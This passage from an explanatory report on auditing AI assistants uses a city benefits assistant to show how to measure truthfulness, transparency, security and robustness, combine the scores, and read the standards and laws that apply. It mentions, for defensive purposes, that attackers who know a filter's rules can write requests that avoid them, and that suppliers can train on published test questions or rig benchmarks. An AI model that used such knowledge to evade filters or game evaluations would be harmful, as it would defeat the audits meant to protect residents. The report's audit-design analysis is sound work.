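Training a small model with differential privacy did little to protect the training data from being reproduced by a large model that learned from it. The researchers measured how much of the continuation of a training email each model reproduced. Private training of the small model lowered its rate from 18% to 14%, but lowered the large model's rate only from 45% to 44%. The large model's rate fell to 26% only when it was trained privately too.

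This is because the small model's privacy guarantee covered only that model's training data, while the large model learned from a separate set of emails and could memorise those. If the supplier says that its assistant is private because it learned from a private model, the auditor should ask which data the guarantee covered and test the assistant itself.

An apparent gain in robustness can also come from the way robustness is measured. Asante and colleagues report that compressing language models generally made them more resistant to attack, measuring resistance as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and attacked inputs. If a model falls from 90% to 60% under attack and its compressed version falls from 70% to 50%, the drop shrinks from 30 points to 20, but the compressed version gets fewer answers right on both kinds of input. The auditor should therefore report both accuracies as well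 as the drop.

### What publication gives away

Transparency and security can conflict even when no training is involved. Publication informs both customers and attackers, but how much it helps each group depends on what the developer publishes.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders test it thoroughly without the developer's permission. It also lets attackers search for weaknesses in private, remove safeguards and run the result on their own machines, and the developer can't take the weights back. Giving qualified outsiders access on the developer's own computers provides some of the benefit of publication, but the developer then decides who qualifies.

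The supplier can choose how much detail to release about its safeguards. If it publishes the exact rules of the filter that blocks requests for personal data, an attacker can write requests that avoid them. If it instead publishes how often the filter failed, in what kind of test and against what kind of attacker, it gives the city the information it needs while revealing much less to attackers. A safeguard that works only while its rules are secret is fragile, because a patient attacker can discover them by trial and error. The auditor should therefore use testers who know the filter's rules, even if the supplier never publishes them.

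Publishing test questions lets other people find faulty ones, but it also lets suppliers train their systems on the questions. An auditor can publish the method and a few sample questions before the test, keep the rest private, and release the full set once it is no longer in use.

An audit creates another security risk because anything given to the auditor can leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that software could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to check the software too, since a summary can leave out important facts.

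### Public disclosure or confidential audit

One response to these risks is to publish less and let auditors examine the rest in confidence. Brundage and colleagues favour this approach for the most advanced AI companies, though they want audit results published too. One of their reasons, apart from secrecy, is that many details need an expert to interpret them. Public documents also rarely state the exact conditions of a test or whether the company held back unfavourable results, both of which an auditor with access to internal records can check. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers.

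Supporters of public disclosure can reply that with a confidential audit, the public must trust the auditor instead of the developer. The developer often pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use internal information. If a developer publishes its evidence, critics it would not have hired can examine it. A developer can also call information confidential when it is merely embarrassing.

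Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and that a separate body oversee them. The public would get a summary or redacted version of the report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would see the full version. These measures are sensible, but most do not exist yet. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits.

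Public disclosure and confidential audits can't replace each other. Public disclosure is better for facts that outsiders can use but that hardly help an attacker, such as known limits, test results and model changes. A confidential audit is better for details of defences and for checking whether the published facts are true. For each item the supplier wants to withhold, the auditor can ask what an attacker would gain from it and whether a less detailed version would remove the danger. If the supplier can't name any harm, disclosing the item doesn't conflict with security, and withholding it should lower only the transparency score.

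### Keeping a secret without lying

An assistant may have to keep information from the person it is talking to. Suppose the city is investigating some residents for fraud, and a resident asks, "Is my claim under investigation?" If it is, the assistant can say so, refuse to answer or lie. MASK, the honesty test, counts a refusal as an evasion, not a lie, so secrecy and honesty appear compatible.

But a refusal can reveal the secret. If the assistant answers "No" to residents who are not under investigation and "I can't discuss that" to those who are, anyone who is refused can infer that they are under investigation. To protect the secret without lying, the assistant has to refuse everyone who asks. Residents who are not under investigation then lose a reassuring and truthful answer. The real conflict is between secrecy and usefulness, and a system that lies sacrifices honesty only to hide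 that conflict.

The auditor can test this with 200 fictitious accounts, half of them marked as under investigation. Someone who can't see the marks reads the assistant's replies and guesses which accounts are marked. If the assistant refuses to answer for all 100 marked accounts and for 10 of the others, a reader who guesses that every refusal means an investigation will be right in 190 of 200 cases, or 95%. If the replies reveal nothing, the reader should be right about half the time. The auditor also counts false denials, because an assistant that always answers "No" would pass the secrecy test while lying about the 100 marked accounts.

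The city should decide which questions justify a blanket refusal and tell residents about the policy. Telling residents that the assistant never discusses investigations doesn't disclose anything about a particular resident.

### Comparing the options

When results conflict, the auditor can organise the choice in four steps.

1. Measure all four dimensions before and after each change, with the same tests and settings. If the supplier makes two changes at once, nobody will know which one caused a loss.
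2. Plot the versions. A chart can compare two measures at a time, so four measures need six charts. A table also works if there are only a few versions.
3. Discard any version if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.
4. Record who chose among the rest, when, from which figures and for what reason.

Suppose the city's supplier builds four alternatives to the current assistant.

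| Version | Correct answers | Documentation items published, of 20 | Attempts that extract protected data | Questions with the same ruling in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current | 92% | 12 | 6% | 74% |
| B: trained on attacks | 88% | 12 | 3% | 76% |
| C: database limits which files the assistant can open | 92% | 14 | 1% | 74% |
| D: as C, and trained on reworded questions | 89% | 14 | 1% | 85% |
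| E: as C, and filter rules published | 92% | 17 | 4% | 74% |

The supplier had offered the city a choice between A and B, which looked like a choice between accuracy and security. C matches A on two measures and beats it on the other two, so the city can discard A. D beats B on all four, so the city can discard B as well. C shows that the supplier could reduce leaks without losing accuracy, and that the original conflict between the two came from the supplier's method.

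C, D and E remain. Choosing D over C would give up 3 points of accuracy for 11 points of consistency. Choosing E over C would add three published items but let three more attempts in every hundred extract protected data. These choices depend on how much the city values each property, which the measurements don't cover. The benefits service, not the supplier, should make these choices, as with the penalty for wrong answers.

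Small differences between versions need careful interpretation before anyone discards one. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares its own training method, RPAT++, with another method, ReBAT, on CIFAR-10 and reports results for both the best version saved during training and the final one.

| Method | Best version: unaltered | Best version: under attack | Final version: unaltered | Final version: under attack |
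|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 82.05% | 50.70% |
| ReBAT with stronger attacks in training | 77.57% | 50.91% | 78.82% | 51.09% |
| RPAT++ | 82.63% | 51.00% | 82.76% | 50.71% |

Among the best versions, RPAT++ beats both forms of ReBAT on both measures, so a buyer could discard ReBAT. Among the final versions, ReBAT with stronger attacks has the highest accuracy under attack, so it stays in the comparison. But it leads RPAT++ by only 0.38 points, or 38 of the 10,000 test pictures, and its ordinary accuracy is almost 4 points lower. In the city's table, B and D also differ by only one point in accuracy, so the auditor should test them on more questions if that point could change the decision.

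The comparison covers only versions that somebody has built. If the supplier had never tried limiting access to files, neither A nor B would have been ruled out, and the city would have believed it had to give up accuracy to gain security. The record should therefore also list the alternatives the supplier considered but did not build, with its reasons.

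## Turning four results into an audit opinion

Suppose the city is choosing between two assistants. The auditor has tested both and put each result on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Truthfulness | Transparency | Security | Robustness | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 50 | 55 | 60 |

A is better on three dimensions and B is far better on transparency, so the results alone don't rule out either system. The auditor can report the four results separately as a profile, apply a floor, or minimum, to each dimension, or combine the results into a weighted total.

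### Profiles, floors and weighted totals

A profile relies on readers to understand each result and take the time to weigh them all. It suits a supplier deciding what to repair, a buyer with technical staff, or an audit whose readers have different priorities. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) takes this approach to language models in general, comparing their strengths and weaknesses one capability at a time.

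Using floors means assuming that high scores on other dimensions cannot compensate for a score below some level. With a floor of 50 on every dimension, B passes and A fails because A's transparency score is 30. Floors suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the city may release an assistant. Points above the floor don't affect the result, so a system with 50 on all four dimensions passes, while one with 49 for transparency and 100 for the rest fails.

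Chance also matters more when there are several floors. A system with a 90% chance of reaching each of four floors has only a 66% chance of reaching them all, if the errors are independent. If B's 55 for robustness came from 200 questions, the true score could be anywhere from 48 to 62. The city therefore has to decide before the test whether the measured score or the lower end of its range must reach the floor, and B also fails if the city chooses the lower end.

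Using a weighted total assumes that a gain on one dimension can make up for a loss on another, at a rate we can specify. With equal weights, one point of transparency offsets one point of security. Doubling one dimension's weight relative to the others gives it 0.4 and the other three 0.2 each.

| Rule | System A | System B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| Double weight on truthfulness | 64 | 60 | A |
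| Double weight on transparency | 54 | 63 | B |
| Floor of 50 on every dimension | Fails | Passes | B |

If transparency has weight *w* and the other three dimensions share the rest equally, A leads by 15 − 60*w* points. A therefore wins when transparency counts for less than a quarter of the total, and B wins when it counts for more. An auditor who reports a weighted total should also report this tipping point, so that the city can see how much weight it would have to give transparency to prefer each system. Weighted totals are most useful for ranking many systems that have already cleared the floors.

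### What a 70 for security could mean

A's 80 for truthfulness might mean that it answered 80% of the questions correctly. Its 70 for security is harder to interpret when the evidence is a review of controls. It could mean at least three things:

- A has 14 of the 20 controls on the auditor's checklist.
- The auditor graded A's controls "good", the fourth of five levels, and someone converted that to 70.
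- The auditor is 70% confident that the controls would stop an attacker like the nosy neighbour.

If the 70 is a count, A could lack the one control that stops the assistant from opening other residents' files, while the ten controls B lacks all concern visitor badges and paperwork. B would then be safer than A despite its lower score of 50. If the 70 is a level of confidence, it depends on how much the auditor could examine as well as on A's defences.

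If the 70 is a converted grade, the number is arbitrary, because the steps between grades need not be equal. Suppose one auditor converts the third and fourth levels to 50 and 75, and another converts them to 50 and 60. Both conversions keep the order, and B's converted score is 50 in each. With the same evidence, A's average is 61.25 under the first conversion, which beats B's average of 60, but 57.5 under the second, which loses to it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues make the same objection in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) to averaging criteria such as interpretability, which can be put in order but have no meaningful scale of differences.

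Results that are all percentages can be just as hard to add. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that a test with widely spread scores can dominate an average, which also rewards progress on easy tests more than on hard ones. If every supplier scores between 88 and 92 for truthfulness but between 10 and 90 for transparency, an equal-weight average in practice ranks them by transparency.

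Profiles and floors avoid this problem because each result can stay in its own units. The city could require at least 90% correct answers, publication of the assistant's known limits and model changes, a database that releases only the signed-in resident's file, and, for at least 85% of questions, the same ruling however the question is worded. These floors would also be better than a minimum of 50 on every result, which would let the city release an assistant that gets 40% of benefit questions wrong.

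### How existing schemes combine results

The simplest method is to add up the scores without weights. The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts its indicators this way. Guldimann and colleagues take a plain average at every step in their tests based on the EU's AI Act. They do this because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But all of a law's requirements normally have to be met, which is a better argument for setting a floor for each one than for averaging them.

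Their results also show that an uninformative test can inflate an overall score. All 12 models scored 0.99 or 1.00 for privacy and data governance, partly because the privacy tests could not detect memorisation in any of them. Including this category raised every model's overall score. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored 0.80 instead of 0.84, and Llama 2-7B 0.65 instead of 0.72. The researchers say that they did not intend to rank models, but a reader who sees only the overall score would not know that part of it came from tests no model could fail.

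Other schemes, such as the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, give more weight to the most informative benchmarks. The index's values are meaningful only for comparing models. This suits the study of trends, but an auditor can't use the index to decide whether a single assistant is good enough.

Averaging ranks avoids mixing unlike scales because it uses only the order of the systems on each test. A ranks first on three dimensions and second on one, so its average rank is 1.25, while B's is 1.75. A wins clearly, although their average scores were tied. But this method counts A's 5-point lead in robustness as much as B's 45-point lead in transparency.

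*AILuminate* (2025) describes a different approach, which grades systems relative to a reference. Version 1.0 of this benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a system prompts about hazards such as violent crime and measures the percentage of replies that break a fixed policy. The reference score is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

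| Grade | Rule | If the reference breaks the policy in 2% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies break the policy | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 1% or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the rate | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the rate | 6% or more |

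Only "Excellent" is an absolute standard; the other grades depend on the reference model's score. If the reference improves from 2% to 1%, a system that stays at 2.5% drops from Good to Fair. This is intended to raise expectations as the technology improves, but it means readers can't interpret a grade without the date and the reference's score. "Good" also means about as good as a fairly small open model, which may not be good enough for housing benefit.

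The overall grade combines results of the same kind, since every reply either breaks the policy or does not, but it can still hide poor performance on one hazard. Suppose a system breaks the policy in 0.5% of replies on each of nine hazards and 15% on a tenth, with the same number of prompts for each. Its overall rate is 1.95%, which is graded Good against a reference rate of 2%. MLCommons therefore also grades each hazard separately.

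The margin of error can span more than one grade, because the software that marks the replies is designed to err toward calling them unsafe. *AILuminate* argues that much of this bias cancels out because the reference's score has it too. That holds only if the software makes similar mistakes on the tested system and the reference, and Fiedler's study of judges found that the mistakes can differ greatly. The benchmark also does not test systems against expert attackers, who would get substantially more unsafe replies.

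### Rankings that move

Averaging ranks can reverse the order of two systems when someone adds a competitor, even if the two systems' own scores stay the same. A plain or weighted average of fixed scores avoids this because each system's total depends only on its own results. Suppose three more suppliers offer assistants that score 40, 50 and 60 for transparency and below 50 for everything else. Each is worse than B on every dimension, but all three beat A on transparency, so A drops from second to fifth there. A's average rank goes from 1.25 to 2 while B's stays at 1.75, which puts B ahead.

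This is a case of a general result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. No method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet three reasonable conditions: it agrees with the voters when they are unanimous, no single voter dictates the outcome, and the order of two options does not depend on a third. Zhang and Hardt applied the proof to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They searched 11 rank-based benchmarks for additions of weaker models that would disturb the order at the top. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one leading model could move by at least half the length of the top group. These are the worst cases the search found, so ordinary additions would usually change the order less.

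Gordienko and colleagues found such changes in real results from 2024 or earlier. They ranked 15 models on a history test by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found similar changes in 44 of 57 subjects.

Majority voting between pairs of models has a different fault, which is that it can fail to produce a winner. On a logic test, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers found such cycles in 51 subjects, although they were searching for sets of measures that would produce them. They also identified patterns of results under which majority voting always gives a consistent order, which an auditor can check for first.

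Adding or removing tests can also change which model ranks first. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied a public leaderboard that averaged six tests for 4,576 models. Two of the tests ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted much the same ability twice. When one of those two was removed, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. Random weights on the six tests changed the leader in 38% of 10,000 trials, and weights close to equal changed it in 12%. An auditor who adds a second test of short factual answers to the total likewise gives truthfulness more weight, perhaps without noticing.

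Some rankings are more stable. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of how well language models use software tools in financial tasks, and its top three models stayed the same under several other ways of weighting and averaging those measures. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that overall rankings were stable when the test questions changed, but that models within one percentage point of each other swapped places more often than expected on four of five benchmarks. The risk of deliberate manipulation is also greatest near the top, where, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), gains on relatively few tests can be enough to change the leaders.

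An audit of four dimensions is likely to be somewhat sensitive to irrelevant changes. Zhang and Hardt found that the more a benchmark's tests differ in how they rank models, the more its overall ranking moves after such changes. The four dimensions can easily rank models differently, as they do for A and B.

### The case for a single grade

*AILuminate* defends a single top-level grade on the grounds that people without technical training have to answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I buy this system?" An insurer likewise has to offer a policy at one price or decline. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will create demand for audits, which is unlikely if neither can use the results. A profile is also easy to ignore. An official with 20 bids to read in an afternoon may look at only one of the four scores, or combine them using weights that nobody has written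 down, whereas others can at least criticize a published formula.

These are good reasons for an audit to end in a clear conclusion, but they don't require it to be an average, since floors also produce a yes or no. An insurer does need one number, the expected loss in money, which depends on how often the assistant leaks data or gives wrong advice and what each failure costs. A score of 60 doesn't include the frequency or the cost of failures. Losses expressed in money could sensibly be added together, but an auditor cannot estimate the chance of some losses, such as theft of the model's weights, well enough to use money as the scale for everything.

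A single grade also gives suppliers a single target. Brundage and colleagues warn that once a metric decides compliance, companies work on the metric instead of the outcome it is meant to measure. Floors have a similar problem, because a supplier can stop improving as soon as it reaches the minimum.

The best compromise is to print the four results alongside a decision about one stated use, made under a rule that the city set before the test. "B meets the city's four minimums for answering benefit questions" is as easy to act on as "B scores 60", and anyone who disagrees with the minimums can see what to dispute.

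### What the opinion must state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to give its scope, its level of assurance, its conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. An opinion on the four dimensions also needs the details that could change a reader's decision. For system B, they might look like this:

| Item | What the opinion says |
|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant as residents use it, for housing-benefit questions in English. The supplier's other products are excluded. |
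| Version | Release 4.2, with the settings and document collection in use from 2 to 20 March. |
| Access | Ordinary accounts, system settings and staff interviews, but no access to the underlying model. |
| Tests and uncertainty | 240 of 400 answers correct (95% range 55% to 65%). 15 of 20 documentation items published. 10 of 20 security controls in place. Same ruling in every wording for 110 of 200 questions (48% to 62%). |
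| Thresholds | At least 50 on each dimension, judged on the measured score. The benefits service set this before testing began. |
| Conflicts found | A stricter filter on uploads blocked more attacks but also rejected more genuine letters. The city chose the looser setting. |
| Untested matters | Other languages, expert attackers, and how the developer protects the model's weights. |
| Expiry | 30 September, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, connects a new tool or has a data leak. |

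The auditor should conclude only what these entries support. Here, that means B's measured scores meet all four minimums, but its true robustness may be below 50 and its security score has no margin. The auditor should also name the ten missing controls, in confidence if necessary, because the city can't judge how serious they are from the count alone. If the supplier had a good reason for withholding its settings, the security entry would be "not examined" rather than zero.

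Before the report is final, the supplier should have a chance to correct factual errors and add missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the supplier's objections alongside the auditor's replies and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. They also suggest that when a company publishes only a summary of the report, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. Otherwise B's supplier could advertise that it had passed the audit and leave out the range for robustness and the opinion's expiry date.

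## Which scoring standards exist and what they leave open

The city set its own minimums for the assistant. Minimums from a published standard would have let it compare one supplier's audit with another's. By July 2026, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published 44 standards and was working on another 48, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. But the city could not have learned from the best-known standards, laws and schemes whether 60% correct answers is enough.

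For each scoring standard, an auditor can ask which of the four dimensions it names, whether it prescribes a test, whether it sets a pass mark, and who may apply it.

### Management systems and their certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. An annex suggests objectives the organisation might adopt, including robustness, security and transparency, but the organisation decides how to measure them and what result is good enough. If the city's supplier set a target of 60% correct answers, checked it every month and acted whenever the assistant fell short, it could well satisfy a certifier on this point, because the certifier mainly examines whether the procedure exists and works, rather than whether 60% is high enough for a housing-benefit assistant.

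ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify these management systems. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and said that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. BSI sells certification itself, so it gains from rules that distinguish it from less regulated competitors. The standard should still make certificates more consistent, but it does not cover auditors who test whether the assistant's answers are correct.

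### Quality, robustness and security

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of the qualities an AI system can have. According to *prEN ISO/IEC 25059 rev*, from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies adopting the model, it provides consistent terms for specifying and measuring quality, and people can use it to check whether a set of requirements is complete. The 2023 edition puts robustness under reliability and transparency under usability, and treats security as a separate quality. If the city's draft contract had requirements for correct answers and security but none for robustness, checking it against the model would reveal the gap but would not supply the missing requirement.

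The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more technical. Its second part, according to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove mathematically that a neural network has a certain robustness property. Like the certificates for image classifiers, these proofs suit small changes to images or sensor readings much better than reworded questions. Whoever applies these methods still has to decide how large a change the system must withstand.

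Other standards that might help the city are unfinished. ISO and IEC are working on a series of standards for testing AI and a standard for evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. The accuracy standard could come closest to a standard for truthfulness.

For security, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline requirements for AI models and systems. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes 13 principles that cover a system from design to the end of its life and address threats such as poisoned data and hidden instructions. Vendors, operators and companies that build AI into larger systems can all use them. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing the specification for how assessors should check the requirements, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European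 standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Without a shared procedure, two assessors could examine the same supplier against the same 13 principles and disagree about whether it complies.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public benefits. If the city were in the EU, an assistant that ruled on claims would probably be high-risk, but one that only explained the rules might not be.

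Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's purpose, the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and the known circumstances that could change them. The provider owes these duties to the city, so it could fulfil them all without publishing anything for residents or researchers.

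Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the article contains none.

The Act's categories differ from the ones an auditor might choose. Article 15 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, and deliberate attempts to change how a system behaves, including inputs designed to make a model err, under cybersecurity. In the test with 50 letters, the auditor divided the 12 successful attacks between information security and robustness, depending on whether data leaked. A report on compliance with the Act would put all 12 under cybersecurity.

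Accuracy is also not quite the same as truthfulness. An assistant might decide 95% of claims correctly but invent the reasons it gives. If the provider declared only the 95%, the figure would be accurate but would not cover the false explanations.

### The harmonised standards

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects for these standards.

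The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the preceding consultation goes well. They will address comments from that consultation in the next version of the standard. They call this exceptional and temporary, but it means that a standard could take effect with unresolved objections.

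The EU then postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were missing. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system in service before its date is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. Mondaq calls the position of public authorities unclear, so an EU city cannot safely assume that its existing assistant is exempt.

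By late 2026 the standards had reached these stages:

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | In development |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | In development |

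Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard on 19 October. The standard covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A provider can therefore gain a presumption that its procedures comply, but cannot yet gain one that its system is accurate or secure. The robustness standard may take longest, since DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of the German standards body's robustness project.

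CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the transparency standard as terms, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, and they describe the accuracy standard in the same way. A standard meant for hospitals, banks and benefits offices can hardly set the share of housing-benefit questions an assistant must answer correctly.

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is more specific. It names five dangers: poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, the provider has to consider how to prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, repair the damage and limit the consequences. The draft also has clauses on types of test, acceptance criteria, and how much testers should assume an attacker knows.

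However, where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while methods are immature, but two providers could both follow the standard and have defences of very different strength. The draft also excludes the ordinary security of servers and networks, which is very important for preventing theft of model weights. An auditor would need a second standard for that, such as ISO/IEC 27001.

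For most listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, the EU AI Act lets the provider assess its own system. It requires an outside body to do the assessment only in some cases, mainly for certain biometric systems. An EU city that wants independent evidence about a benefits assistant would usually have to ask for it in the contract.

The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

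Outsiders have also questioned how the standards bodies work. According to a document from the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, people preparing a report on the process asked the Commission in January 2025 about the bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the AI committee. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission in November 2025 for more openness. This matters because a committee that decides what counts as adequate testing also decides what harm is acceptable, and companies with products to sell have an interest in those decisions.

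### Turning the Act into tests

Guldimann and colleagues published the COMPL-AI framework in 2024, before the official standards were ready. It starts with six ethical principles in the EU AI Act, such as "technical robustness and safety" and "privacy and data governance". They collected the legal requirements under each principle, translated them into technical requirements, and looked for an existing benchmark to test each one.

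Some requirements had no usable test. The Act's principles call for "appropriate traceability and explainability" but don't specify how much is appropriate. Better research could provide ways to measure explainability, but someone with authority has to choose the required level. Legislators often leave such words open on purpose so that judges can consider the circumstances. For example, an error rate of 8% might be appropriate for questions about opening hours but unacceptable for decisions about rent.

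Where tests existed, the smaller of the 12 models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and nearly all the models did poorly on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Those scores describe models from 2024 or earlier. The method remains more useful than the scores because it lets an auditor trace each test to a legal requirement and see which requirements have no test.

COMPL-AI's makers state that it has no legal force. It combines the duties for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models and labels each requirement with its category. An auditor of the city's assistant would have to select the requirements that apply to the assistant and run the tests on the finished product.

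### American laws and promises

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors rather than the tests they run. Mondaq describes the laws as the first state rules on who may conduct AI audits.

Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with a state agency. Auditors must not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Each report must cover the audit's scope, results, limitations and remedies, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years.

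SB 813 creates a higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. A company does not have to hire one. If someone sues it over harm caused by its model, an audit under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

Neither law prescribes a test or a pass mark. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor who only measured, for a customer's own use, how many benefit questions an assistant answers correctly might not be conducting one. SB 813 also allows companies to reuse earlier assessments that met similar requirements, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might contribute to an audit even if nobody tested the system's answers to obtain it.

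According to Random Lengths News, the experts whom Newsom convened in September recommended on 18 November that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. They also recommended that companies be required to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Both changes would need new rules, and the standards would still have to be written.

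At the federal level, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It describes four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. As the National Law Review explains, the accord is voluntary and sets no technical standards for what auditors must test. It also doesn't set qualifications for auditors, define their independence, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could therefore meet its commitment with either a six-month examination by specialists or a week of interviews.

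### A commercial test

BSI announced three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. The one for finished language-model applications is closest to what the city needs. It can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance to the context, toxic language and the quality of summaries. The customer receives the results and a description of the product's strengths and weaknesses. Biometric Update mentions no pass mark and no tests for data leaks or attacks.

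BSI's scheme for risk management, by contrast, leads to a certificate and a "Mark of Trust". A supplier could display this mark beside an assistant that BSI had never tested for correct answers. The third scheme assesses high-risk biometric systems against the AI Act, but it is a pilot because BSI is not yet an official assessor under the Act. The city should therefore ask which scheme a supplier's BSI certificate comes from.

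### The answers compared

| Instrument | Dimensions it names | Prescribes a test? | Sets a pass mark? | Who may apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Robustness, security and transparency, as possible objectives | No | For the management system only | Any organisation; certifiers issue the certificates |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | None | No | For certifiers only | Certifiers and the bodies that accredit them |
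| ISO/IEC 25059 | Correctness, robustness, security and transparency, as terms | No | No | Anyone |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness | Methods of proof to choose from | No | Anyone |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security | Assessment specification in development in January 2026 | Requirements, but no score | Vendors, integrators and operators |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | Only "appropriate" levels | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases |
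| prEN 18282 (draft) | Cybersecurity, including attacks on the model | Types of test | Acceptance criteria, with room for justified alternatives | Providers |
| COMPL-AI | Robustness, privacy and transparency, among others | Yes | No | Anyone, without legal effect |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | None | No | No | Registered auditors from 2029, and a voluntary higher tier |
| White House accord | None by name; lists cyber, biological and chemical dangers | No | No | Auditors that each company chooses |
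| BSI's scheme for language-model applications | Truthfulness, as correct and consistent answers | Yes | None announced | BSI |

Only COMPL-AI and BSI's scheme come with tests ready to run on a language model, and neither specifies what score the city should demand. The city could still check its contract against the list of qualities in ISO/IEC 25059, require the supplier to meet ETSI's security principles, and commission a test like BSI's of whether answers are correct. It would have to set the numbers itself, for example "at least 90% correct on 400 new questions that two benefits officers have marked".

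### Whether audits should share a standard

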